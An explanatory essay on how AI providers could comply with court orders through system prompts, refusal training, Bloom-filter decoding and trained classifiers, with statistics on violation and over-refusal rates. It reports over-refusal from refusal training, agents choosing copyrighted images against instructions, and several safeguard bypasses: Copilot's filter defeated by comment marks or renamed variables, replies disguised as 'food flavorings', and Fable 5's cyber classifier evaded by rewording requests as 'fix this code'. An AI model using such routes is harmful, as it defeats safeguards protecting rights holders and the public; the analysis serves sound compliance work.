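| 0.05 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 95% | €0.5 million |

At first, the expected penalty falls more slowly than the number of violations. Cutting violations by 80%, from five a day to one, lowers the penalty by only 36%. The company would reach the order's €10 million limit in about 101 days at five violations a day, and in more than five years at 0.05 violations a day.

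Going a year without a violation is far harder than going a day without one. For a 95% chance of doing so, the violation rate would have to fall to about one in 356 million requests.

Real violations also cluster, such as when a trick for evading the safeguards spreads online. For the same average rate, clustering means more days without violations and more violations on the remaining days. The claimant has to find the breaches, too. At a violation rate of one in 10,000, a foundation sending 100 relevant requests a day would see a violation on about one day in 100, although the company would be in breach almost daily.

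Under article 611d of the Dutch Code of Civil Procedure, the court that set a penalty can lift, suspend or reduce it if the party is permanently or temporarily unable to comply. The Benelux Court of Justice, which interprets these rules, treats compliance as impossible when it would be unreasonable to demand more effort and care than the party has shown. Penalties that fell due before compliance became impossible remain payable.

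xAI could comply by stopping Grok from undressing anyone, so to obtain relief it would probably have to persuade the court that this is too much to ask. Napster faced the same difficulty, because it could always comply by staying offline.

### Orders that reach across borders

A company may try to limit the burden of compliance by changing its service only in the country whose court issued the order. Courts have differed on whether that is enough.

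*Google v CNIL* arose after the French data protection authority fined Google €100,000 for refusing to remove links from all versions of its search engine worldwide. The people concerned had a right under EU law to have the links removed. In 2019 the Court of Justice held that EU law requires removal from the versions for all member states, but not worldwide. Google also had to prevent users in the EU from reaching the links through other versions, or at least seriously discourage them, so it could comply even if some users still reached the links. The court added that EU law does not forbid a worldwide order, and it took the same view in *Glawischnig-Piesczek*.

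In *Google v Equustek* (2017), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld an order requiring Google to remove a company's websites from its search results worldwide. Equustek, a small technology company, had accused that company, a former distributor, of selling Equustek's products as its own. Google had already removed 345 of the distributor's pages from its Canadian site, but the court upheld the worldwide order because buyers could still find other pages or use a foreign version of Google. A federal court in California later barred enforcement of the order in the United States, but the Canadian courts left it in place.

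AI companies, like search engines, can usually estimate a user's location from their internet address. The Amsterdam order is harder to confine geographically because its first prohibition depends on where the person in the picture lives. The Amsterdam District Court reasoned that if X helps to spread undressed images of Dutch people outside the Netherlands, the damage still occurs in the Netherlands. Even if xAI blocked users in the Netherlands, it would therefore be in breach whenever someone in Texas used its model to undress a photograph of a woman who lives in Utrecht.

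About one person in 450 lives in the Netherlands. Suppose Grok made undressed images of people chosen at random from the world's population, without checking where they lived or whether they consented. To have a 95% chance of undressing no one who lives in the Netherlands on a given day, it could make only about 23 such images that day worldwide. This supports Offlimits' view that the order effectively applies worldwide.

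*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a similar problem at Anthropic. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to bar all foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored access in stages and made Fable 5 available worldwide again on 1 July, after training a classifier to block the safeguard bypass that had prompted the order.

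## System prompts and refusal training

A company that must stop an output quickly will probably start by instructing the model not to produce it. It can write the rule into the system prompt or use refusal training, which changes the weights so that the model declines certain requests. Both measures rely on the model to comply, because no separate software checks the reply.

### Ranking the operator above the user

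The model receives the system prompt and the user's message as one sequence of tokens. Special markers show where each message begins and who sent it, but the model processes a rule with the same arithmetic as any other text. A rule such as "Do not reproduce song lyrics" makes the model more likely to begin a refusal and less likely to begin the song, but the probability of the song usually stays above zero.

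Nothing in this arithmetic puts the operator's text above the user's, so developers train models to rank them. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe the ranking at OpenAI. Its own system message comes first, then the message of the developer who builds on the model, then the user's, and last any text that a tool returns. They define the responses the model may give step by step:

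B_i = B_(i−1) ∩ C_i if the two sets overlap, and B_i = B_(i−1) if they do not

The system message ranks above the user. Suppose it forbids the lyrics of a named song. If the user asks for a summary of the song in German, the model can satisfy both the system message and the user, and it should. If the user asks for the full chorus, no response can satisfy both, so the model should follow the system message.

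Training makes a model break its rules less often, but doesn't eliminate violations. The OpenAI team trained GPT-5-Mini by reinforcement learning, which rewards responses that pass a test. A second model wrote user messages meant to make GPT-5-Mini break its rule, and revised them after seeing which ones worked. A short program then scored each response, for example by searching it for a banned word. The average score on 16 sets of tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. The team also paid 127 people to try to make the models break their rules. They succeeded in 36% of tasks against the original model and 12% against the trained one. They made an average of 52 attempts per task against the trained model, and a claimant looking for breaches of a court order can be just as persistent.

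More varied training helps. Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, added cases in which the system prompt and the user set incompatible tasks. In one, the instruction in the system prompt is to put the user's message between two labels, but the user asks the model to swap capital and small letters in the system prompt. The correct response puts the user's message between the labels without acting on it. After training on 9,544 such cases, the small open model Qwen3.5-9B kept 34 percentage points more of its normal performance when instructions conflicted. The researchers did not test it against attackers who adapt to the new training.

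*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) compared 32 model configurations on 499 conflicts between a system prompt and a user. On average the models followed the system prompt 84.6% of the time, and GPT-5.4 did so 98.3% of the time. Models followed limits on topics and opinions more often (93.8%) than rules on wording and format (84.5%). On one set of direct requests, compliance rose from 78.3% to 93.2% when the system prompt added clauses such as an instruction to ignore attempts to override the rule.

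With those clauses, GPT-5.4 passed all 99 scenarios in each of five runs. Even if the 495 results were independent, they would show only that the violation rate is probably below 0.6%. The service in the earlier example needed a rate of about one in a million to have a 95% chance of a day without violations.

### Merits and limits of a prompt

An operator can change or restore a system prompt in minutes. A 100-word rule adds about 135 tokens to each request, which costs very little. *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models* (Wei, Shi and colleagues, 2024) reports that Microsoft's Bing Chat had a general rule against violating copyright in its prompt. In the paper's own tests, such prompts reduced copying but did not fully prevent it.

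A system prompt applies only to services whose operator includes it. Many companies access a model through an API, which lets their software send it requests, and they write their own prompts. Anthropic's published ban on lyrics is in the prompt for its consumer apps, so a karaoke app built on Claude would not automatically include it. A provider can, however, add its own message that takes priority over the developer's, as OpenAI's ranking of instructions allows.

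A prompt that forbids a claim also has to contain it. "Do not say that taxes fund Campact" puts the false claim into the model's input, and a user who persuades the model to repeat its instructions will see it. Writing "Campact says that donations fund it" avoids this. The problem is worse if the court has sealed the order to protect someone's privacy, because the prompt may reveal that person's name. In tests by McCauley and colleagues, models obeyed restrictions on disclosing information only 82% of the time on average. Willison got Claude to describe unpublished instructions just by asking about them.

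A model can also replace a forbidden word and still convey its meaning. In an example from Guo and colleagues, a system message banned the word "pixel". When asked to define the word, the model described a "picture element" but still wrote "pixels per inch" later in the reply. Even a consistent substitution would probably not satisfy an order against a false claim, because such an order can also cover equivalent outputs.

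### Many orders, many rules

A worldwide service may receive hundreds of court orders, and a system prompt that lists them all would be long. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 20 models follow long lists of instructions by asking them to include up to 500 specified words in a business report. When given 500 words, the best model included 68% of them.

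That limit is out of date. Arize, which sells monitoring tools for AI, repeated the test with newer models in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026). These models included all 500 words, so Arize lengthened the list. GPT-5.5 still included 99% of 5,000 words, while DeepSeek V4 Pro began to miss some at about 750. Claude Opus 4.7 often refused the task because a safety classifier reacted to combinations such as "anthrax" and "cyanide". A system prompt that lists many prohibited subjects might also set off a classifier.

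Including a required word is easier than following most legal rules, but models still fail when given many such simple rules at once. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave five models between 10 and 160 rules for a short essay, including banned words, required words and an exact closing sentence. An essay counted as a success only if it followed every rule. Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded 94% of the time with 10 rules, 24% with 40 and never with 80. The other four models' success rates were also at or near zero with 80 rules.

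These results are compatible because small failure rates add up across many rules. A model that follows each rule 99% of the time, independently, will follow all of 80 rules in 45% of its replies. At 95% per rule, the figure is 2%. For court orders, the rate per rule matters more, since a request for one song usually risks violating only one order. Anthropic avoids a list of separate rules by banning nearly all lyrics published since 1929, but that also blocks lyrics no court has protected.

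*Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) found that compliance with formatting rules fell by 2–21% when models had to perform another task at the same time. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026), a review of this research, reports that compliance with prohibitions hardly fell, which is encouraging because most court orders are prohibitions.

Long conversations are a greater concern. *SEQUOR* (2026) tested rules taken from real conversations and found that compliance declined even when there was only one rule. Kutomanov reports that compliance fell over 50 turns by more than 11% with a single rule and more than 38% with several. An operator can repeat the rule during the conversation. In the tests of task load, making the rule more prominent and adding a reminder at the end brought compliance back to 90–100%. Such additions help less when a model already ranks instructions well. Guo and colleagues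 found that the additions reduced their trained model's capability more than the original's, and that some lowered the trained model's compliance.

### Refusal training and the lawful requests next door

Refusal training puts the prohibition into the model's weights, so it also applies when developers write their own prompts, and there is no written instruction for users to extract. It takes longer than editing a prompt, and the model's developer must test the new weights and make sure that the next model learns the same refusals. The training doesn't remove memorised text from the model. It only makes the model less likely to produce it.

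The developer collects forbidden requests and writes a refusal for each. It also needs similar requests that are lawful, with proper answers. For the orders described earlier, the pairs might look like this:

| Prohibited output | Request to refuse | Similar request to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lyrics of "Atemlos" | Write out the second verse | What is the song about? |
| False claim about Campact | Write a post saying taxes fund Campact | Who funds Campact? |
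| Undressed images of real people | Remove the dress in this photo | Make the dress in this photo red |

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the quantity that training reduces as

L = α Σ l(forbidden request, refusal) + (1 − α) Σ l(lawful request, answer)

Here l is a penalty that shrinks as the model gives the desired reply a higher probability, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the refusals. If α = 1, the lawful examples have no weight, and a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score.

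The experiment came close to that result. The researchers removed the harmful part from harmful requests in the training data. For example, a request for instructions on stealing documents from a locked filing cabinet became a request for instructions on retrieving them legally. Before training, a version of Llama 3 with its safeguards removed refused 4% of these harmless requests. After training on refusals alone, it refused all of them. Even when lawful examples had 80% of the weight in training, it refused 71%. The model had linked refusal to everything in the harmful requests, including harmless phrases such as "can you help me".

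The choice of lawful examples made a large difference. The model refused 96% of school mathematics problems after training with about 22,000 general examples, but 1% after training with 248 examples that closely matched the harmful requests. With the matched examples, it also failed to refuse 8% of harmful requests in one test, compared with 1.4% with the general examples and 86% before any refusal training. These were small, older models, and the researchers detected refusals by searching for stock phrases, so a commercial model's figures will differ.

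Guo and colleagues measured the same effect in GPT-5-Mini. Their training included lawful requests that looked forbidden, such as a request for a password that the system message describes as not confidential. When they left these out, the model's failure rate on such requests rose from 5% to 17%, while its rate of failing to follow the higher-ranked rule fell from 5.9% to 4.3%. A company facing daily penalties might accept more over-blocking in return for fewer violations, since the users it wrongly refuses cannot impose penalties.

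The wording of refusals in training examples also affects how often models refuse harmless requests. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, separated the stock apology in these examples from the reason for refusing. Training on the apologies made models react to surface features, such as the word "shoot" in a question about where to take photographs. Training on the reasons alone reduced false refusals and kept safety at a similar level. A training example for a court order about song lyrics should therefore probably explain that the text is protected, and might offer a summary instead.

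### Agents under a legal restriction

An agent, a model that uses tools to carry out tasks, can break the law through what it does as well as what it writes. *Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026) tested whether agents avoid copyrighted pictures when free ones are available. Each agent had to choose one picture from a folder for a website, a line of merchandise or an investor presentation. The folder held 100 public-domain photographs from the US National Park Service and 100 similar ones from a commercial library. An agent could tell them apart by opening a picture's metadata (the information stored with the file), which included a copyright notice.

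The researchers tested 11 models released by December 2025, with 240 runs for each combination of task and instructions. They also gave the tasks to 176 people without legal training. The table shows how often the chosen picture was copyrighted, averaged over the three tasks.

| | Copyright not mentioned | Respect copyright | Hurry | Hurry and don't worry about copyright |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 36% | 2% | 36% | 48% |
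| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38% | 11% | 40% | 21% |
| GPT-5.2 | 40% | 13% | 43% | 26% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 50% | 25% | 54% | 66% |

Half the pictures were copyrighted, so choosing at random would give a violation rate of 50%. Without a reminder, Llama-4-Scout did no better than chance, and the commercial models did only somewhat better. A one-sentence reminder about copyright cut Claude's rate by more than two thirds, but it still chose a copyrighted picture about one time in nine. People who received the same reminder almost never chose one. The figures for people are rough, because there were only about 15 participants per task and instruction.

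All seven commercial models chose fewer copyrighted pictures when the user dismissed copyright than when nobody mentioned it. Hui and colleagues suggest that the mere mention of copyright may have made these models more careful. The four open models did worse, as people did.

The researchers also examined 100 violations. In about 45%, the agent never opened the metadata. In about 25%, it did but either assumed the user had already obtained the rights or lost track of which pictures were restricted. In about 10%, it recognised the problem but put the user's wishes first.

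Restrictions on tools are no more dependable. In tests by McCauley and colleagues, models obeyed a ban on one particular tool 89.5% of the time, but a ban on all tools only 53.2%. Text that a tool retrieves can also contain instructions, such as a line on a lyrics site telling AI systems to reproduce the full page. Models resisted such instructions in 69.6% of tests on average.

An operator can often enforce these restrictions in software, for example by disconnecting a forbidden tool. In the picture test, it could have made the submission tool reject any file with a commercial copyright notice. That would have prevented every violation, as long as the notices were present and correct. When the researchers removed the notices, many models' violation rates rose substantially.

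## Filters that block exact text

A filter works even when the model doesn't follow its instructions. The simplest kind searches the finished reply for the protected text and, if it finds a match, discards the reply and has the model try again. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022), Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues point out that a model that has thoroughly memorised a passage may keep producing it. If it does so 99% of the time, the service will need 100 attempts on average to get a reply it can show. The researchers therefore designed MemFree decoding, which checks each token before adding it to the reply.

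### How MemFree stops a line

The operator first cuts the protected text into every possible run of n consecutive tokens and stores the runs. Take two lines of an invented song, and treat each word as one token:

> I left my lantern on the harbour wall
> and the tide came in and carried it away

These lines have 17 words. If n = 6, they contain 12 runs, beginning with "I left my lantern on the" and "left my lantern on the harbour". The software then repeats four steps for each new token:

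1. The model computes a probability for every possible next token.
2. The software joins a likely candidate to the last n − 1 tokens and looks up the resulting run.
3. If the run is on the list, the software sets that candidate's probability to zero.
4. It rescales the other probabilities and picks a token as usual.

Suppose the model has written "I left my lantern on" and gives "the" a 95% probability of coming next and "a" 3%. The software removes "the" because it would complete a stored run, and the probability of "a" rises to 60%. If the model picks "a", it may continue with "harbour wall and the tide". The software then removes "came", which would complete another stored run, and the model might pick "rolled" instead. The result is "I left my lantern on a harbour wall and the tide rolled in and carried it away". It contains no stored run, but 15 of its 17 words match the song.

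MemFree is very good at the narrow task of preventing exact copies. Ippolito and colleagues tested the open model GPT-Neo 6B on 30,000 passages from its training data. The model reproduced more than 12,000 of them exactly without the filter and four with it. Those four had appeared fewer than ten times in the training data, and the filter checked only for runs of text that appeared at least ten times.

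MemFree can also block text that the model did not memorise. Wei and colleagues note that it works on passages that a search tool has just placed in the model's input, so it could stop a chatbot from copying lyrics off a website. However, MemFree needs access to the model's token probabilities. A company that uses another company's model through an API often lacks this access and has to filter the finished text instead.

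### Looking up runs in a Bloom filter

A list covering a large publisher's catalogue or a whole training set can be enormous, so MemFree stores its runs in a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that Burton Bloom invented in 1970.

A Bloom filter is a row of m bits, all initially 0. To add a run of text, the software applies k hash functions, formulas that each turn the text into a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. The same text always gives the same positions, so the software can look up a run later by computing them again. If any of the bits is 0, the run is definitely not on the list. If all of them are 1, the run is probably on the list, but other entries may have set those bits by coincidence.

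Cao (1998), in *Bloom Filters*, gives the probability of such a false positive. For N stored runs, it is approximately

(1 − e^(−kN/m))^k

With ten bits per run and seven hash functions, kN/m is 0.7, so about half the bits are 1. A false positive requires all seven bits to be 1 by chance, which has a probability of about 0.8%. With twenty bits per run and fourteen hash functions, the probability is about 0.007%.

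A reply of 500 tokens needs about 500 lookups. A false-positive rate of 0.8% produces four false positives per reply on average, while at 0.007% only about one reply in 30 will contain any. When MemFree hits a false positive, it usually replaces one word. A false positive is more serious in a filter that discards whole replies, so the operator should check each match against the original text.

Ippolito and colleagues needed 1.6 gigabytes to store the repeated runs of text in 800 gigabytes of training data, but storing every run would have taken 40.5 gigabytes. One processor core performed 10,000 lookups in about 50 milliseconds. A filter for nine songs of 400 tokens each would need less than 9 kilobytes, even at twenty bits per run.

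An operator cannot delete a song from a basic Bloom filter, because setting its bits back to 0 could also remove other entries. If a court lifts an order, the operator has to rebuild the filter from the remaining texts. Cao describes a variant that avoids rebuilding by storing a small counter at each position instead of a single bit.

### Choosing the length of a run

The value of n determines how much copying the filter allows and how much harmless text it blocks. The table shows this for the two invented lines.

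| n | Stored runs | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 | Blocks "the tide came" in an answer about the sea and "came in and" in many stories |
| 6 | 12 | Spares most ordinary sentences but allows five words of the song in a row |
| 15 | 3 | Allows either line in full, since neither has more than nine words |

Ippolito and colleagues chose n = 10, which they consider cautious. Their filter covered a large, general training set, so it also caught stock phrases, the names of American statutes and the album title "Sgt. Pepper's Lonely Hearts Club Band". A filter containing only nine songs would avoid most of these problems. But a song's title may also be one of its lines, as with "Atemlos durch die Nacht" in the Munich case. Because that full title is four words long, a filter that blocked runs of four words would stop ChatGPT from naming the song.

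A filter that checks runs of ten tokens can block very short phrases in languages other than English. GPT-Neo's vocabulary is based on English, so it splits foreign words into many small pieces. For example, the German words "für verfassungswidrig" and a full stop make up ten tokens. In one set of Russian texts, 42.9% of all ten-token runs matched the filter, although the filter's error rate was only about 1%. An operator can avoid this problem by counting words instead of tokens.

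A filter that blocks any run of n matching words cannot identify a lawful quotation, whatever the value of n. The model may produce the same run of words for a critic quoting two lines of a song in a review and for a user who wants the whole song for free, and the filter will block both.

### Near-copies that pass

Small changes can defeat a filter even when nobody is trying to evade it. GitHub's Copilot, an assistant that completes code, had an optional filter that blocked matches of about 150 characters with public code. Ippolito and colleagues asked it to complete a famous function from the video game Quake, and the filter stopped it. When they put a comment mark at the start of each line, Copilot wrote out the whole function as comments. It also completed the function after they translated the variable names into French. In other tests, Copilot's output passed the filter because it contained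 small errors or different capitalization, though nobody had asked for those changes.

The researchers found the same weakness in ordinary prose. They gave a version of GPT-3 the openings of 42 open-source software licences, and it continued 30 of them almost word for word. When they doubled the spaces between words, it still continued 25, with the same double spacing. An operator can catch such copies by ignoring extra spaces, punctuation and capitalisation when comparing texts, but this would not catch synonyms or a translation of the song.

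*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) measures how much near-verbatim copying an exact comparison can miss. Llama 2 70B had a 0.07% chance of producing one passage of Virginia Woolf's *Orlando* exactly, but about a 41% chance of producing it with at most five small edits.

A filter that blocks short runs of matching tokens will catch many near-copies, because some stretches between the edits remain intact. But replacing five evenly spaced tokens in a 50-token passage leaves no unbroken run longer than eight, so a filter that checks for 10-token matches (n = 10) would block nothing.

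*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) tested MemFree on larger models with passages from 16 copyrighted novels and with n from 3 to 10. The goal was to remove at least 75% of the copying beyond what a model trained only on openly licensed text produces. MemFree reached that target in one of six comparisons, with a considerable loss of quality, though it barely slowed the model down. The test may understate what a filter can do under a court order, because for each prompt it blocked only the stored passage that a search ranked most relevant. An operator with a list of named songs can block all of them at once.

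### Rewriting and refusing with BloomScrub

MemFree works on one token at a time, so it can damage a sentence without changing it much. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement*, found replies that closely followed the original except for missing word endings and stray spaces. Their system, BloomScrub, lets the model finish and then has a second model rewrite the copied parts.

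BloomScrub stores every run of 25 characters in a Bloom filter, ignoring differences in capitals, punctuation and spacing. It then checks each 25-character run in the reply, moving one character at a time, and joins consecutive matches into longer quotations, so 26 consecutive matches make a quotation of 50 characters. Because long quotations require many consecutive matches, a single false positive does little harm.

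If a quotation reaches a set length limit, the system instructs the second model to reword it. The system then checks the new version and repeats the process if the quotation is still too long. After a fixed number of failed attempts, it can refuse to answer.

The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on 28,000 New York Times articles and asked it to continue them. Without protection, about 20% of its replies contained a quotation of more than 100 characters. Rewriting reduced this to 0.0%, but 10.9% of replies still had a quotation of more than 50 characters. With refusals switched on and a limit of 50, that figure also fell to zero, so about one reply in nine must have become a refusal. Ordinary users would see far fewer refusals, because this model was trained on the articles it was asked to continue. Some of the quotations that remained after rewriting were long names, such as "the Fundamentalist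 Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints", which has 62 characters.

Zhang and colleagues call this protection certified, meaning it guarantees that no reply will contain a word-for-word quotation longer than the chosen limit from the stored collection. The guarantee holds only if the system refuses whenever rewriting fails. It does not depend on how well either model behaves, because a Bloom filter never misses a stored run.

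The guarantee does not cover paraphrases, texts that the operator has not stored, or quotations shorter than the limit. The length limit matters for lyrics because song lines are short. The two invented lines have 37 and 40 characters, so either could pass a limit of 50. A chord sheet, which prints chords between the lines, could reproduce an entire song without one long quotation. In the newspaper test, the worst reply still shared 63 words with the original article in scattered pieces, compared with 157 without protection. An operator who must suppress a song should therefore also limit the total matching text in a reply.

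Rewriting also suits news better than songs. Copyright does not protect the facts in an article, so a thorough rewrite can be both lawful and useful. A user who asks for a song's lyrics wants the exact words, and a version with a few synonyms may still count as an equivalent output, so the operator might do better to refuse.

### The names ChatGPT would not print

In late 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT could not write the name David Mayer. It stopped with an error message and ended the chat. 404 Media reported that this happened even when someone asked it to read "reyam divad" from right to left. That request did not contain the name in its normal order, so the software was evidently checking the reply. A report in the AI Incident Database also attributes the errors to a hard-coded filter on the model's output.

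Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* lists five other names with the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. Hood, an Australian mayor, was probably the first. In 2023 ChatGPT's output named him among those found guilty in a bribery case, but his lawyers said he had reported the bribes to the authorities (Fortune, 2023). He later settled with OpenAI out of court.

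Turley, an American law professor, had complained that ChatGPT invented a sexual harassment accusation against him. The other cases are less clear. Zittrain, a Harvard professor who has lectured on the right to be forgotten, told The New York Times that he did not know why the chatbot reacted to his name (*Why Wouldn’t ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor’s Name?*, 2024). He had never asked OpenAI to exclude him. OpenAI would not discuss individual cases but said ChatGPT may withhold information about people to protect their privacy.

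OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and it fixed the error within days. The other five names remained blocked at first. In April 2025 the advocacy group MRC Free Speech America (2025) was still criticising the treatment of Turley. OpenAI does not appear to have announced whether it later unblocked the remaining names.

The filter was a crude way to prevent defamation. It stopped ChatGPT from repeating the bribery claim with Hood's name attached, but also from explaining that he had reported the bribes. It also blocked answers about everyone who shared a blocked name, such as the British theatre historian David Mayer. The model could still repeat the false claim without naming Hood if a user asked about "the Australian mayor in the banknote bribery case".

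Willison (2024) noted that the filter affected only the consumer ChatGPT apps, not the API, so chatbots that other companies built on the API could still print the names and any false claims about those people. If a court order covered the API, OpenAI would have to add a filter there too.

### Why songs suit a filter and claims do not

The lyrics in the Munich case are well suited to a filter because the list is short, the wording is fixed, and GEMA can supply the texts, much as the record companies had to give Napster details of their songs. The operator would need to store the lyrics of every common version of each song, including live recordings that change a line. A filter that blocks short runs of matching words should stop nearly all direct copies if the operator applies it to every product and also limits the total amount of matching text.

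The operator also has to keep the original lyrics, or be able to get them again, to confirm matches and rebuild the filter. This is awkward when the order concerns unlawful copying, because the stored lyrics are a copy too. The operator should probably ask the rights holder or the court for permission to keep them. A Bloom filter reduces the problem because nobody can read the lyrics directly from its bits, but anyone who has the filter can test whether a particular line is in it.

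A false claim has no fixed wording for a filter to store. In the Hamburg case, five expressions for "tax money", six verbs and four ways of referring to Campact give 120 versions of the claim, before any change of word order or language. The model can also split the claim over two sentences, naming Campact in one and writing "It lives on public money" in the next. Blocking that second sentence would also block true statements about public broadcasters and universities.

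A filter that blocks exact text also cannot distinguish a prohibited claim from a denial that repeats its words. That requires a trained classifier that evaluates the meaning of the whole reply.

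## Classifiers that block a kind of content

Unlike a filter, a classifier can catch the false claim about Campact in wording that nobody has listed. But it also misses some prohibited outputs and flags some lawful ones.

### Training a classifier from a written rule

A classifier learns from thousands of labelled examples, and on the day of a court order few real ones exist. Developers therefore have language models write them. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how Anthropic does this for weapons information. They start with a "constitution", which lists forbidden and permitted kinds of content in ordinary language. For the Campact order, the forbidden list might contain claims that taxes fund the organisation, and the permitted list might contain questions about its donors and reports on the court case. The training then has four steps:

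1. A model without refusal training writes requests that cover both lists, and replies to them.
2. A second model removes any refusals that have slipped in.
3. Software multiplies the examples by translating them, rewording them and adding known tricks for evading safeguards.
4. The developers add ordinary harmless text and train a language model to tell forbidden examples from permitted ones.

The permitted list limits over-blocking. An early prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's consumer service. The developers then expanded the permitted list, moved the thresholds and varied the examples more. A later version, which covered only chemical weapons, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in the 5,000 conversations tested.

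Wrong labels in the training examples produce a wrong classifier. Mazza and Levi (*BARRED*, 2026) had several models debate each label before using it. They needed only a description of the task and a few unlabelled examples, and the small classifiers they trained outperformed large commercial models given the rule in a prompt.

### Checking the request, the reply or both

A classifier on the request can stop a forbidden task before the model starts, but it must predict the reply's content from the request alone. "Who pays for Campact?" is a harmless question that may still get a false answer. A classifier on the reply can catch that answer, but users can tell the model to disguise its reply. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports that attackers told Claude to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", which made the reply look harmless on its own.

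Anthropic responded with a classifier that reads the reply together with the request. Paid testers found 2 serious weaknesses in 226,000 attempts against it, compared with 13 in 695,000 against separate classifiers for requests and replies. The rate was about half as high, though two cases are too few for a precise comparison.

Chatbots usually show a reply while the model is still writing it, and the operator cannot take back what the user has already read. Sharma and colleagues' classifier therefore estimates after each token how likely the complete reply is to be harmful, and stops the reply once that estimate passes the threshold. In one test, a software error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the reply. That is about 95 words, enough to contain the whole chorus of many songs.

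Even without such an error, part of a prohibited output can get through. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), a classifier that checks every token raised its first alarm, in nearly 86% of cases, in the sentence that human reviewers had marked. One sentence of a song lyric may already breach the order. An operator could hold back each sentence until the classifier has checked it, which would delay the reply slightly.

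Repeated checks also create more chances for a false alarm. *SentGuard* (2026) counts a lawful reply as wrongly blocked if the classifier flags it at any point. If each check has an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, a reply checked after each of its 30 sentences has about a 3% chance of being cut off. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) describes one remedy, which is to wait until the classifier has flagged k tokens before cutting off the reply. A higher k produces fewer false alarms but lets more prohibited text through.

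### Thresholds and rare requests

Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, of which 100 seek the prohibited output. A classifier that catches 99% of these and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest will stop 99 prohibited requests and about 50,000 lawful ones. Only about one flag in 500 is correct, because lawful requests are so much more common.

If b is the share of requests that seek the prohibited output, r the share of those that the classifier catches, and f the share of lawful requests that it wrongly flags, the share of flags that are correct is

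rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

The operator can raise or lower r and f by moving the threshold, but only together. The middle row below repeats the example, and the other two rows use invented but plausible figures for the same classifier.

| Threshold | Prohibited requests caught | Prohibited requests missed | Lawful requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99.9% | 0.1 on average | 500,000 |
| Medium | 99% | 1 | 50,000 |
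| High | 90% | 10 | 5,000 |

The best threshold depends on what each mistake costs. Let V be the cost of a missed violation and B the cost of blocking a lawful request. If the score is an accurate probability p, the operator saves money by blocking whenever

p > B / (B + V)

Large penalties give a company reason to over-block heavily. If a violation costs €10,000 and a wrong refusal costs 10 cents in lost goodwill, the company should block any request with more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of being prohibited.

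The operator can also increase the share of flags that are correct by using the classifier where prohibited requests are more common. In an image-editing tool where 1% of requests seek to undress someone, two thirds of the same classifier's flags would be correct. But it would still miss 1,000 of every 100,000 prohibited requests, so a tool can have few false alarms and still allow many violations.

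### Current accuracy and cost

Checking everything with a large classifier is expensive. Sharma and colleagues' version added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Cunningham and colleagues reduced the cost by checking in two stages. The first stage is a probe, a simple formula that turns the numbers Claude computes while writing into a score and costs almost nothing to run. If the score is high, a separate classifier examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores.

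Anthropic ran this system alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025 without letting it block anything. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system would have refused 0.05% of requests. It used 3.5% as much computing as Anthropic's previous classifiers. If those classifiers increased total computing by about as much as Sharma and colleagues' version did, the new system increases it by less than 1%.

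Testers spent about 1,700 hours attacking the classifier system and found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts. Cunningham and colleagues counted a weakness as serious only if one technique produced detailed answers to more than five of eight weapons questions. A single prohibited answer would not count, although a single lyric can breach a court order. The result shows that the system is hard to defeat broadly, but not how often it would let a violation through.

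### The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5

The central issue in the June 2026 order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline was how well such classifiers worked. Anthropic had released Fable 5 on 9 June as the public version of Mythos 5, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The two are the same model, but at launch Fable 5's classifiers sent risky requests to Claude Opus 4.8.

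Anthropic deliberately set these classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. At launch, Anthropic said they triggered in under 5% of sessions. As The Hacker News (2026) points out, this figure includes correct blocks, so false alarms affected fewer sessions. The effect on some subjects was large, however. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the safeguards reduced the model's score on a test of graduate-level science from 93% to 56%.

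Researchers at Amazon soon found a way past the cybersecurity classifiers. Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, read their report and described the method. The researchers gave Fable 5 software with known or planted flaws. It refused to "review the code for security issues" but complied when they wrote "fix this code" instead. They then turned the results by hand into scripts that test the repairs. The model has to find a flaw to fix it, so an attacker could use the same request to look for flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

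Amazon took its findings to the US administration on 11 June. The next morning, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat.

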